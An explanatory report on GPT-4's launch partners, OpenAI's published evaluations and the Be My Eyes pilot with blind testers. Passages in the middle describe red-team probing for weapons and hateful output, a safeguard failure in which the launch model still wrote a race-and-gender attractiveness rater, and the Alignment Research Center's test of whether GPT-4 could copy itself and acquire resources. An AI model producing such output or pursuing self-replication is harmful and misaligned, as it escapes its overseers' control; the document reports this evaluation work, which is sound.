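# What GPT-4's launch partners discovered about the model

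## Who used GPT-4 before its release, and on what terms?

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released on 14 March 2023. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, and can then answer questions, draft letters or write computer code. GPT-4 was more reliable on hard tasks than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of the chatbot ChatGPT. GPT-4 could also accept images but replied only in text.

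By launch day, some outsiders had already been using GPT-4 for weeks or months. OpenAI presented six of them, the launch partners, as organisations building on the model: Be My Eyes, Duolingo, Khan Academy, Morgan Stanley, Stripe and the government of Iceland. All six appear in iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Set to Power Duolingo Max, Khan Academy*, a news report from that day. The partners tried GPT-4 on the work of tutors, financial advisers and support staff, whereas OpenAI's published tests were largely exams, academic benchmarks and checks for dangerous behaviour. They were therefore well placed to learn things about the model that OpenAI had not written down.

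### Some terms

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in text from the internet and from licensed sources. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes the process for Icelandic. A person entered a prompt, the model generated four answers, and the person chose the best one and edited it into an ideal answer. OpenAI then used the results for further training.

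Most of what the model can do comes from the first stage, but much of it is hard to reach without the second. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that the base model (GPT-4 before RLHF) "requires prompt engineering to even know that it should answer the questions". Getting a model to show an ability it has is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools such as a calculator, or more training. A tester who prompts a model poorly may well conclude that it cannot do something it can. Developers can also use the system message, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, such as to act as a tutor and never hand over the answer.

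A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. An eval is a repeatable test that scores a model's answers on a fixed set of tasks. A red team is a group that a developer asks to probe a model for harmful or unsafe behaviour before release. OpenAI described the work of GPT-4's red team in a system card, a public document on a model's risks, safety tests and safeguards. The technical report, published alongside it, covers test scores and general properties.

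### From the end of training to image input

- August 2022: OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began to recruit outside experts for its red team, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*.
- Late August 2022: OpenAI opened a customer preview, a private offer of the unreleased model to selected paying customers. The date comes from a participant, the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a podcast episode from two weeks after launch.
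- August or September 2022: Khan Academy got its first look at the model.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5. Fortune ranked its arrival with that of the Netscape web browser.
- Early February 2023: Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without naming it, and employees of Be My Eyes began testing the model on images.
- 10 March 2023: OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the version it was about to release.
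- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4 with text input only, to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers from a waiting list.
- 25 September 2023: OpenAI began the wide release of image input under the name GPT-4V, after a trial with more than a thousand developers, as it reported in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

ChatGPT was released in the middle of this period, so the earliest outside users had tried GPT-4 before the public saw the weaker model. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 throughout, so people who tried it in September 2022 used a slightly different model from those who tried it in March 2023. A failure or success that an early user remembers may not have been reproducible at launch.

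### Who had access, and to which version

The red team consisted of more than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. They looked for potential harms by, for example, asking the model how to build weapons of mass destruction or trying to get it to join in antisemitic attacks, according to Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*. They worked with early versions, including one that followed instructions but had minimal safeguards, and then with versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI excluded image input from the first system card, so the findings it published from this group concern text. The company conceded that the experts it chose tended to have higher degrees or industry experience, that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection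 probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

Preview customers seem to have had no such brief. Labenz's company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI and had been paying OpenAI "a couple thousand bucks a month" for a plan that included an account manager. He told 80,000 Hours, another podcast, that Waymark got into the preview because it had been a good source of feedback. It received a text-only model under a code name, with no chat interface. The model could handle about 8,000 tokens at a time, enough by Labenz's estimate for a 45-minute conversation. Labenz later joined the red team as well.

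The launch partners had to build working products, and five of them did so with text. OpenAI gave image input to only one partner at launch, Be My Eyes, so its testers are the main outside source on the model's ability to interpret images in the months before September 2023.

Microsoft's case was different. It had struck a $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January 2023, according to *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), and put the model straight into a consumer product. On launch day, GeekWire reported, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that anyone who had used the new Bing preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version of GPT-4, as many had assumed. Members of the public had therefore been testing the model since about 7 February without knowing it. Microsoft's researchers also explored the image version, and *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and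 authors* (OpenAI, 2023) refers readers to their work.

A few early users fit none of these groups. Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's original funders, recalls in an essay for the investment firm Greylock that he asked GPT-4 for a lightbulb joke in July 2022. OpenAI says training ended in August 2022, so either he used an unfinished version or he misremembers the date by a few weeks.

### The six launch partners

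Khan Academy is an American nonprofit that offers free online lessons. When GPT-4 launched, it announced Khanmigo, a tutor for students and assistant for teachers, and opened it to a limited number of participants. Accounts differ on when Khan Academy first saw GPT-4. In *Brave New Words* (2024), its founder, Salman Khan, writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, emailed him in the summer of 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release and seven before GPT-4's. That points to a date between the end of July and the middle of August. The Computer History Museum's *Sal Khan on AI + Education* (2025) summarises a talk in which he said he received the model that summer. But Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, dates the "first peek" to September in her slides, *AI and Education*. According to Lawfare's review of a book by the journalist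 Josh Tyrangiel, OpenAI approached Khan in both 2021 and 2022.

These accounts can mostly be reconciled. The email could have come in August and the demonstration in September, which Khan might still have thought of as summer. He describes getting access on the same Friday as the demonstration. An approach in 2021 would show at most earlier contact, since GPT-4 was not finished then. The later steps are clearer. OpenAI extended access to about thirty more Khan Academy staff, who began prototyping and red-teaming with OpenAI in December, and Khan Academy held a company-wide hackathon in January 2023. Because Khan Academy did some red-teaming itself, the distinction between partner and safety tester is less clear.

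Be My Eyes is a Danish company whose app connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers, who describe what the phone's camera shows. According to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, a small group of employees began testing a GPT-4 assistant in early February 2023, but OpenAI dates the collaboration and early access to the image model to March. Perhaps the later date marks the start of the pilot with blind users. The company opened a waiting list at launch, according to its *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer) for People who are Blind* (2023). As the title shows, it later renamed the assistant Be My AI, and in September it began rolling it out to hundreds of thousands of users.

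Duolingo runs a language-learning app with more than 50 million monthly learners. It announced Duolingo Max, a paid tier with two features built on GPT-4: Role Play, a conversation partner, and Explain My Answer, which explains a learner's mistakes. OpenAI's *Duolingo* doesn't give the date the company first got access, but Duolingo's lead engineer, Bill Peterson, says in it that his team had a convincing prototype within a day. Duolingo had already tried GPT-3 in a chat feature and judged it not quite ready.

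Morgan Stanley (2023) announced an internal service for its wealth management division, which advises private investors. The service would answer advisers' questions from the bank's own research and link to the source documents. Jeff McMillan, who ran the project, told the trade magazine Financial Advisor that the relationship with OpenAI had begun more than a year earlier, so it must have started with an older model. It is unclear when the bank's staff first used GPT-4, but by March 2023, 300 advisers and support staff were testing it.

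In early 2023 Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, took 100 employees off their usual jobs to look for uses of GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Stripe* (2023). They listed 50 ideas and judged 15 of the resulting prototypes strong enough to consider building into Stripe's platform, including tools for customer support and fraud detection.

Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, initiated the country's partnership with OpenAI because he was concerned that a language with so few speakers would be used less as daily life moved onto computers. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, assembled 40 volunteers to do the RLHF routine described above. Theirs was the only one of the six teams whose job was to change the model itself. The team had finished one round by the time OpenAI published its account of the project. In that account, OpenAI does not say when the volunteers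 started.

### Why OpenAI chose them, and what it asked in return

Khan gives the fullest account of OpenAI's motives, which he heard from Altman and Brockman. They expected GPT-4 to excite people and possibly unnerve them, and wanted to launch it alongside a few trusted organisations with socially positive uses. They also wanted help measuring the model's abilities, particularly on college-level biology questions, of which Khan Academy had thousands. Bill Gates later explained the interest in biology to Khan. Gates had told OpenAI that he would be really impressed only when a model could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for college credit.

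According to the most direct witness, OpenAI wanted both publicity and evaluation. Other accounts stress the publicity. *GPT-4 and Text-to-Speech Make Visual Content More Accessible*, from the language-industry publication Slator, describes the early collaborators as hand-picked to show off what the model could do. Lawfare writes that the company hoped to borrow some of Khan's credibility.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in these arrangements. It was still a small business in 2022, with revenue that Labenz recalls as perhaps $25 million to $30 million. According to *OpenAI Gears Up for Business*, a summary of reporting by the news site The Information, it hired its first head of sales that June, and her team then offered corporate customers access to GPT-4 together with engineers to help them build on it. The summary lists Khan Academy and Morgan Stanley among those customers. McMillan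 described the bank's arrangement as co-development, in which his team could telephone the people who had made the model when it had a problem. Findings could reach OpenAI quickly this way, but they did so through a sales relationship, and the public accounts that came out of it are sales material. OpenAI's web pages on Khan Academy, Duolingo, Be My Eyes and Iceland all end with an invitation to learn more about ChatGPT for business. Partners chosen as a showcase had more reason to publicise their successes than their failures.

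The confidentiality terms are harder to document. OpenAI gave preview customers a code name for GPT-4, Microsoft waited five weeks to disclose that Bing ran on the model, and the partners published their announcements together on launch day. This suggests that there were confidentiality agreements, but it doesn't show what they covered or when they lapsed. As a result, almost nothing the partners published about GPT-4 dates from before 14 March 2023, and what they knew in 2022 has to be pieced together from later recollections.

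### What counts as a finding

What the partners learned falls into four kinds.

- An ability is something the model can do. Stripe found that GPT-4 could work out what a business does from a sparse website, at times more accurately than its human reviewers.
- A limit is something the model fails at or does unreliably. A blind tester reported that it had confidently described an item that was not on the menu.
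- A method is a way of getting better work out of the model. Morgan Stanley taught its advisers to describe the client's situation in a full sentence instead of typing keywords.
- A user need is something people turn out to want from the product, and is a fact about them more than about GPT-4. Blind testers wanted to know what faces looked like, their own included.

An unreported capability is an ability that GPT-4 had at launch but that OpenAI's launch documents did not describe. An ability counts even if OpenAI knew about it and left it out. OpenAI was also still finding uses for image input on launch day, when it wrote that it was "constantly discovering new and exciting tasks" the model could tackle. OpenAI improved the image model while Be My Eyes was testing it, so something the model did in August 2023 is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do at launch in March.

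## What had OpenAI reported about GPT-4 by launch day?

OpenAI published three main documents about GPT-4 on 14 March 2023: the technical report, the system card and a launch page on its website. Whether a partner's finding was new depends on what these documents contained. They cover exam performance and possible misuse at length but contain little about the kinds of work the partners were using the model for.

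OpenAI has edited the documents since GPT-4's launch. The system card, for example, now has a passage on DALL·E 3, an image generator released later. Most of the text still describes the launch version.

OpenAI published a good deal on how GPT-4 performed and almost nothing on how it was built, withholding its size, hardware and training data for reasons of competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a retrospective on the company's models, credits it with setting a precedent by presenting benchmarks, safety disclosures and limitations together. Critics at the time focused more on the omissions. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complaining that a 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the training data. Both views are fair, but only the material on performance matters for judging what the partners discovered.

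### Exams and benchmarks

In the technical report, OpenAI gives results for more than 30 exams and contests designed for people, and for seven standard benchmarks. A selection:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bar exam for US lawyers | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) |
| Advanced Placement (AP) Biology | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
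| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Leetcode programming problems, hard | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| GSM-8K (school maths problems) | 92.0% | 57.1% |

GPT-4 did very well on exams that test knowledge but no better than its predecessor on essays about literature. Its GSM-8K score slightly overstates its ability, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data.

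For most multiple-choice exams, OpenAI's testers adjusted their prompts on one exam and then ran a second, unseen one for the score. Human grading was slow, so they did not tune prompts for written answers. They gave the model one attempt at each written question, using their best guess at a good prompt. A better prompt might have produced better answers, and the partners spent months looking for better prompts. The scores also come from more than one version of GPT-4. The multiple-choice results are from 1 March 2023, the written answers from 23 February, and the Biology Olympiad from December 2022.

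OpenAI also translated MMLU into 26 languages, including Icelandic, and GPT-4 beat the best earlier English-language score in 24 of them. But MMLU's questions are multiple-choice, so they test whether a model can read a language, not whether it can write it well.

OpenAI came closest to testing ordinary use when it compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or to its service for developers. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI didn't break the figure down by task, so readers can't tell whether the gain came from homework, business letters or code.

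### What OpenAI had shown of image input

There was less evidence of how well GPT-4 handled images. OpenAI later described the technical report as covering vision through academic tests and exams, but its testers had transcribed the pictures into words for every written-answer question and for the whole Biology Olympiad, so those parts did not test vision. 9to5Google reported that GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile in the Olympiad "thanks to image input", but the technical report gives the same score for the version without image input. Where the model did see the pictures, they helped on some exams and not on others. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, it scored 163 out of 170 with images and 157 without. On the AMC 10, a school maths contest, it scored 30 out of 150 with images and 36 without.

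OpenAI added seven worked examples. In one, GPT-4 explains why it is funny to plug a bulky old monitor connector into a smartphone. In the others, it adds two figures from a chart, solves a physics problem written in French, notices a man ironing clothes on the roof of a moving taxi, summarises photographed pages of a research paper, and explains two jokes. All seven use legible pictures that someone had chosen because they were interesting.

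The launch page also had a table of results on eight vision benchmarks, which Labelbox, a company that sells data-labelling tools, has reproduced. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on questions about text in photographs, against 37.9% for the best comparable general model, and 88.4% on questions about scanned documents. On general questions about photographs it scored 77.2%, below the 84.3% of a model trained specially for that benchmark.

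OpenAI cautioned that these numbers "do not fully represent the extent of its capabilities". The caution suited a company selling the model, but it was probably true. *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*, a digest of later research, reports that the image model's captions contained more detail than the reference captions in the test sets, and that the researchers concluded existing benchmarks would not adequately measure its ability. A score based on resemblance to a short reference caption gives no credit for correct details missing from that caption.

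Some abilities appeared only in other launch material. 9to5Google reported that OpenAI's website showed GPT-4 proposing recipes from a photograph of raw ingredients, and OpenAI's customer story about Be My Eyes describes it doing the same with the contents of a fridge. Built In's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4, Its Most Advanced Language Model Yet* mentions a picture of helium balloons that GPT-4 correctly predicted would fly away if someone cut the strings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 is a safer and more useful ChatGPT that understands images* (2023) reports that, in a livestream for developers, Brockman had GPT-4 turn a handwritten note into a working website. A blind tester who got a recipe from a photograph of a fridge was therefore using a capability that OpenAI itself had reported.

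OpenAI published almost nothing in March about the risks of image input. It put images "explicitly out of scope" in the first system card, along with customers' own further training of the model. OpenAI didn't publish the separate card for vision, which also describes the pilot with blind users, until 25 September. That card thanks 25 outside experts, only three of whom had been on the March list. The experts found limits that none of the March documents mention. For instance, GPT-4V sometimes merged two neighbouring labels in a diagram into a term that doesn't exist, and when asked to choose between states from pictures of their flags, it favoured whichever flag came first.

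### The limits OpenAI stated

OpenAI was frank about GPT-4's general weaknesses. Its technical report says that the model hallucinates, makes reasoning errors, knows little about events after September 2021 and doesn't learn from experience. It can also accept obviously false statements from a user and give wrong answers confidently without checking its work. RLHF had made this last problem worse. Before RLHF, the model's stated confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but afterwards the match was much looser.

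A partner that found GPT-4 inventing facts had therefore confirmed a published limit. It could still learn where the errors occurred, how often, and how they harmed people who relied on the answers. OpenAI's figures were mostly comparisons. For example, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on an internal test of factual accuracy that OpenAI had designed to be hard.

### What the red team looked for

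The system card is about harm and lists twelve areas of concern, including disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, economic effects and people's over-reliance on the model. OpenAI started testing from a guess about where the worst risks lay and adjusted as results came in.

OpenAI names 41 of the more than 50 experts. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, and reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, most for about $100 an hour. If that held for everyone, the whole group spent about 500 to 2,000 hours. The 300 people testing GPT-4 at Morgan Stanley would together have passed 2,000 hours after seven hours each.

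Much of the card compares the version OpenAI released with an early version that had minimal safeguards. When asked where to buy unlicensed guns online, the early version suggested websites, while the launch version refused. OpenAI also included cases where the safeguards failed, such as one in which the launch version still agreed, after a short caveat, to write a program that rated people's attractiveness by race and gender. OpenAI warned that it had picked its examples to illustrate particular risks, so they are weak evidence of how common such answers were.

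Some testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 could shorten the research by several hours in some cases without loss of accuracy. OpenAI attributed this to the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that non-experts could follow. The same ability would be useful to a financial adviser or a student, but OpenAI reported it as a danger and published no figures for its harmless uses.

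Some of the negative results came from weaker versions of GPT-4 than the one the public got. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources on its own, and found it ineffective. The center had no access to the final model, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. It also couldn't train the versions it tested further for the task.

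### Tutoring, company documents and blind people's photographs

OpenAI wrote on the launch page that image input "lets the user specify any vision or language task". Taken literally, that covers every such task, so it is too broad to help decide what counts as unreported. It is more useful to ask whether OpenAI had published a test result or a worked example for the task in question, or for one close to it.

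On tutoring, OpenAI had published the exam scores, which show that GPT-4 could answer many questions on biology and economics. Because exams reward giving the answer at once, the scores don't show whether it could find out what a pupil had misunderstood or hold back an answer for ten minutes. The launch page also included an unscored sample conversation with a Socratic tutor. The red team included people with expertise in education, but they too were looking for harm. Murgia reports that Anna Mills, who teaches writing at a community college in California, tested the model for "learning loss".

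OpenAI had reported slightly more about work with supplied documents, which is closer to how a company would use GPT-4 on its own files. It measured what it calls closed-domain hallucinations, in which the model is told to use only a supplied text and adds something that isn't there. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding them. But OpenAI gave only the improvement, so a bank couldn't work out how often GPT-4 would still invent something. The test documents weren't a bank's research library either. The nearest example came from a red teamer who connected GPT-4 to tools that searched scientific papers, modified molecules and checked whether they were for sale. GPT-4 used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The red teamer was probably Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, who told Murgia about a similar set-up.

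OpenAI admitted some uncertainty about how well GPT-4 handled long documents. It offered a few customers a version that could take in about 50 pages at a time, but wrote on the launch page that it was still improving that version's quality and would welcome feedback on how it performed in practice.

OpenAI published no test on photographs taken by blind people. VizWiz, a public benchmark of such photographs, had existed since 2018, but it isn't among the eight benchmarks in the launch table. Someone who can't see the screen may cut off half the label or miss the object altogether, and a useful assistant has to notice this and say which way to move the phone. None of OpenAI's seven examples required this.

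OpenAI may have known more than it published. The technical report credits 16 employees under "Novel capability discovery" and four under "Real-world use case evaluations", but it has no section of results under either name. One of the 16, Filipe de Avila Belbute Peres, is also listed among the staff who worked with the launch partners. The system card explicitly mentions the partners' experience once. OpenAI understood from conversations with them that developers could build and revise applications more easily on GPT-4, including some that had been possible with GPT-3.5 but that nobody had explored because the older model was so "sensitive".

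### Criticism from the red team, and OpenAI's reasons

Many of the red teamers who spoke to Murgia thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, praised OpenAI for removing overt toxicity. Others thought the testing was too narrow, though not all in the same way.

Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, wanted testing to continue after release because "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment". She proposed a public register of incidents. Her point applies most directly to the launch partners, who were putting the model into real environments, and it applies to useful behaviour as much as harmful behaviour.

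Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher who tested GPT-4, found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said the model had at one point "acted like a white person talking to me". OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English and from an American point of view.

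Two more wanted the testing to reach beyond the model itself. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called for much more robust evaluations before anyone connected such models to the internet. Aviv Ovadya of Harvard told Marketplace that red teaming mostly protects the system under test, while GPT-4 could damage public trust and institutions. He wanted early access for people building defences against that damage, an approach he called "violet teaming". The critics in these two accounts wanted broader tests of risk, and none said OpenAI had failed to find out what the model was good for.

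OpenAI's reasons explain some of the gaps in what it reported. OpenAI says it concentrated on safety problems to encourage further work on them, "not because they necessarily outweigh the potential benefits". It chose areas where earlier models had caused trouble or where users were showing interest. According to the launch page, it held back image input to prepare the feature with a single partner first. OpenAI also worried about speeding up a race between AI developers, and forecasters it had hired predicted that a quieter launch would help. That gave it some reason not to advertise every ability, although it still launched GPT-4 with six showcase partners.

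OpenAI didn't claim that its testing was complete. It described the release as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from what happened after release. It warned developers to plan for capability jumps "in the wild", since new prompting methods or further training could get more capability from the same base model. To collect failures, it released Evals, its software for writing and running tests. It started with ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong and asked outsiders to send in more.

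## What did blind testers learn about GPT-4's image descriptions?

Be My Eyes' testers supplied photographs taken by blind people, which OpenAI's published tests lacked. The public record of their trial consists of comments, anecdotes and headcounts, with no scores. Independent researchers later measured some of the same things, though mostly on newer models.

### From 200 testers to 16,000

A tester took a photograph in the app, and GPT-4 returned a written description for the phone to read aloud. The tester could then ask questions about the picture. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the feature from March to early August 2023. By September the group had grown to 16,000, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, or about 1.5 each. Be My Eyes' *Announcing 'Be My AI'* (2023) reports over 19,000 testers on 25 September,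 perhaps because the company counted later in the month.

The fullest account from inside the pilot is *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (2024), a speech Mike Buckley gave as chief executive of Be My Eyes to the National Federation of the Blind in July 2023. By then the testers had held more than 7,000 sessions with the AI and were adding about a hundred a day. At that rate they would have reached 10,000 by early August, the figure Be My Eyes gave when it announced that it would admit people from its waiting list on 14 August, so the company's numbers are at least consistent with each other. The first stage was small compared with later use. In September, users asked for more than twice as many descriptions in a day as the original group had held sessions in five months.

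The original testers reported problems in a WhatsApp group, which passed a thousand messages, and then on Slack. They weren't a cross-section of blind people. Those Buckley thanked by name included Mark Riccobono, president of the federation he was addressing. People like that are probably good at spotting and reporting faults, but they may get better results than a beginner.

Be My Eyes already knew from its own surveys that some users avoided calling volunteers. They didn't want to talk to a stranger, who might see a messy kitchen, or they thought someone else needed the volunteer more. The testers objected to the name "Virtual Volunteer", and the company dropped it at their request.

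### Menus, fridges, maps and web pages

Brian Fischler, a blind comedian in New York, was one of the first users to get access. In NPR's *What will AI mean for the popular app Be My Eyes?* (2023), he says that the app scanned an entire menu and that he then asked it to read him only the chicken dishes. Buckley told the federation that testers had used the app to find the vegetarian option. Phones could already read printed text aloud, but Fischler was impressed that he could ask for just the part he wanted.

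Another tester demonstrated GPT-4's descriptions of menus, food packaging, greeting cards and weather maps in a podcast for AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products. AppleVis thanked Be My Eyes for permission to record it. The uses that Be My Eyes collected from testers included reading cooking directions on a popcorn box and identifying buttons on dishwashers with flat controls that can't be felt.

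Independent interviews support the claims about labels and buttons. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, spoke to 14 blind and low-vision people who had used Be My AI for at least two months. Five had used it to learn the keypads of household appliances. For a microwave, it gave the number of rows and columns of buttons, then listed them in order. Another participant used it to identify an emblem that a text-recognition tool could have missed, which showed that a packaged food contained no gluten, dairy or sesame.

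The evidence on meals is thinner. Buckley told NPR that the company had photographed a refrigerator and that the AI had listed the ingredients and said what they could make for dinner. OpenAI had advertised this use at launch. One of Xie's participants got a recipe for chicken, pasta sauce and onion, with cookware and timings, but he had typed in the ingredients himself, so his example doesn't show whether GPT-4 could identify the food in a photo of a fridge.

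OpenAI's boldest claim was about maps. It wrote in its customer story that one user had located themselves on a railway map and received "point-by-point instructions" for reaching their destination safely, but it gave no name, city or route. Xie's participants had more modest successes. After a human assistant directed one woman to gate 12 at an airport, she used the app to get to gate 13. Another woman was looking for an office, and the app described a "wall with door" without reading the number on it. She also complained that it mentioned stairs ahead without saying how far away they were or whether they went up or down. So although the railway story is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could read a map at least once, it is poor evidence that the model could guide someone through a station.

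Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, the chief technology officer of Be My Eyes, said in OpenAI's story that GPT-4 could pick out the important part of a web page and read or summarise it, and could also condense a shop's search results. This would help people who use screen readers, programs that speak a page piece by piece. He didn't describe a particular page or say how often the summaries left out something important. A user surveyed for McDonnall's *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About “Sighted” Assistance* mentioned a narrower use, finding out which menu item was selected on a screen.

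Follow-up questions mattered in nearly all these tasks, because the first description often missed what the user wanted to know. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same 14 interviews and adds 50 of Be My AI's descriptions, 28 of them from social media. In one, the app described a photograph of eggs in a frying pan and their surroundings in detail, but the user had to ask whether any shell had fallen in. Eleven of the 14 participants asked follow-up questions of this kind, and a blind user may need several to find out what there is to ask about. One participant complained that the app "loves to make general descriptions" and doesn't know what to focus on.

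### Invented objects and badly aimed cameras

Other testers, like the one who heard about a nonexistent menu item, received false descriptions. The Be My Eyes app wrongly described the cane of Bryan Bashin, the company's vice-chairman, as having a red tip. A blind writer for the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) found that GPT-4 nearly always mistook the writer's guide dog harness for a purse or some other leather object, sometimes with a caveat and sometimes confidently. In the GPT-4V system card, OpenAI acknowledged that testers were worried about basic errors delivered with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence".

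Four of Xie's 14 participants had received descriptions with invented details. The app described an object behind one woman. She looked for it, found nothing, and asked a sighted person, who confirmed it wasn't there. The app also described objects beside another woman's dogs, but she knew her house well enough to dismiss the description.

More participants, eight of the 14, reported difficulty aiming the camera. The app could often recognise that a picture was blurred or cut off, but it didn't explain how to take a better one. It asked one woman to put the label in the frame, but she didn't know how. A human volunteer, by contrast, had noticed that another participant was sitting in the dark and told her to turn on the lights. Six participants also found the app inadequate for the dials on washing machines or thermostats. One of them called a volunteer, who watched through the camera as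 she turned her thermostat from 69 to 71.

### A bottle with the calories out of shot

A badly aimed photograph is especially dangerous when the model doesn't detect that something is missing. Agarwal and Mowar tested this on GPT-4V in *Shifted Reality*, using photographs taken by blind people from the VizWiz collection. They rotated, darkened, blurred or cropped each picture and compared the model's answers before and after.

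Agarwal and Mowar showed GPT-4V a picture of a bottle of V8 fruit and vegetable drink and asked how many calories it contained. GPT-4V correctly answered 50 per serving. When they cropped the number out of the picture and asked again, it still answered 50 and even gave the serving size. It had apparently relied on what it learned about the product in training, but there was no indication of this in the answer.

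Suppose the manufacturer had changed the recipe and this bottle contained 80 calories per serving. If the photograph showed the number, the model could read it and answer 80, but otherwise it might well still answer 50, in the same words and with the same assurance as before. A blind user would hear a plausible number and couldn't see, as a sighted person could, that the photograph didn't contain the answer.

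The usual ways of checking don't help much here. The bottle feels the same whether it contains 50 calories or 80. If the user asks "Are you sure?", the model still has only the same incomplete photograph and outdated knowledge. A new photograph that showed the number might settle the matter, and so might a sighted person, but the user first needs a reason to doubt the answer. The precise number and serving size make doubt less likely.

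GPT-4V sometimes admitted when it was unsure, and Agarwal and Mowar found no harmful change in its answers when they darkened or blurred pictures. It also handled almost every rotation, although it identified an upside-down toy of the Hulk as the Green Goblin, a different comic-book character. But they tested only eight pictures for cropping and 16 for each of the other changes, so their results illustrate the problem but don't show how common it was.

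The example also suggests a bias in the pilot. Testers could report only the errors they noticed, and to notice one they needed another source of information, such as a familiar room or a sighted friend. Their reports are good evidence that GPT-4V invented things, but they probably understate how often it did, particularly with print, where touch and memory are of little use.

### Medicines, allergens and crossing the street

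Be My Eyes warned testers not to rely on the AI to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. It also said the AI should never replace a white cane or a trained guide dog. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* still include the warnings about medicines and allergens, and its help page *Using Be My AI* tells people not to use the feature to read dosages.

Users could leave the AI session and call a human volunteer at any time, either to check an answer or because the AI had failed to give one. At launch, Be My Eyes had also promised that the tool would offer a volunteer automatically when it couldn't answer. That would help with a photograph the model recognised as unreadable, but not with the V8 bottle, because the model had given an answer.

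The woman who read the allergy emblem was using Be My AI for something the company had warned users not to trust it with, and her case appears in the study as a success. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans in March 2025, about three quarters of whom used Be My AI. To read a medicine label, 39 said they would use only AI always or most of the time, and 32 said the same for allergens. More than half said they rarely or never had a sighted person check a description of a product.

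Some got completely wrong names for medicines. One discovered a mistake only because a course of tablets seemed to last too long, and then called the pharmacy. These people were using various tools, by then running on later models, so we can't infer from their experiences how often GPT-4V misread labels in 2023. But their experiences do show that a warning isn't enough to keep people from using a convenient tool for risky tasks. Privacy may be part of the reason, since more than half preferred to use only AI when personal privacy mattered most.

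### What improved, and how we know

OpenAI reported that it had "noticeably reduced" the frequency and severity of hallucinations and other errors during the pilot. Testers noticed that the model had got better at recognising text and that its descriptions had improved in quality and depth. These improvements are plausible because OpenAI was updating the model, and one of McDonnall's respondents also said the feature was getting better all the time. But neither OpenAI nor Be My Eyes published an error rate from the beginning or end of the pilot. Some of the apparent improvement could have come from testers learning to take better photographs and ask better questions.

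OpenAI went further, writing that the testing had "determined" that Be My AI could meet informational, cultural and employment needs. McDonnall's results support the enthusiasm but are less encouraging about employment. Her research centre surveyed blind and low-vision workers and job seekers in 2023, when Be My AI still ran on the original GPT-4, and 76 gave an opinion of the feature. All but one said something positive. Eleven also said something negative, six said they couldn't or wouldn't use it at work or preferred human help there, and three didn't trust its accuracy. The survey collected opinions, so it can't show how many satisfied users had received wrong answers without knowing it.

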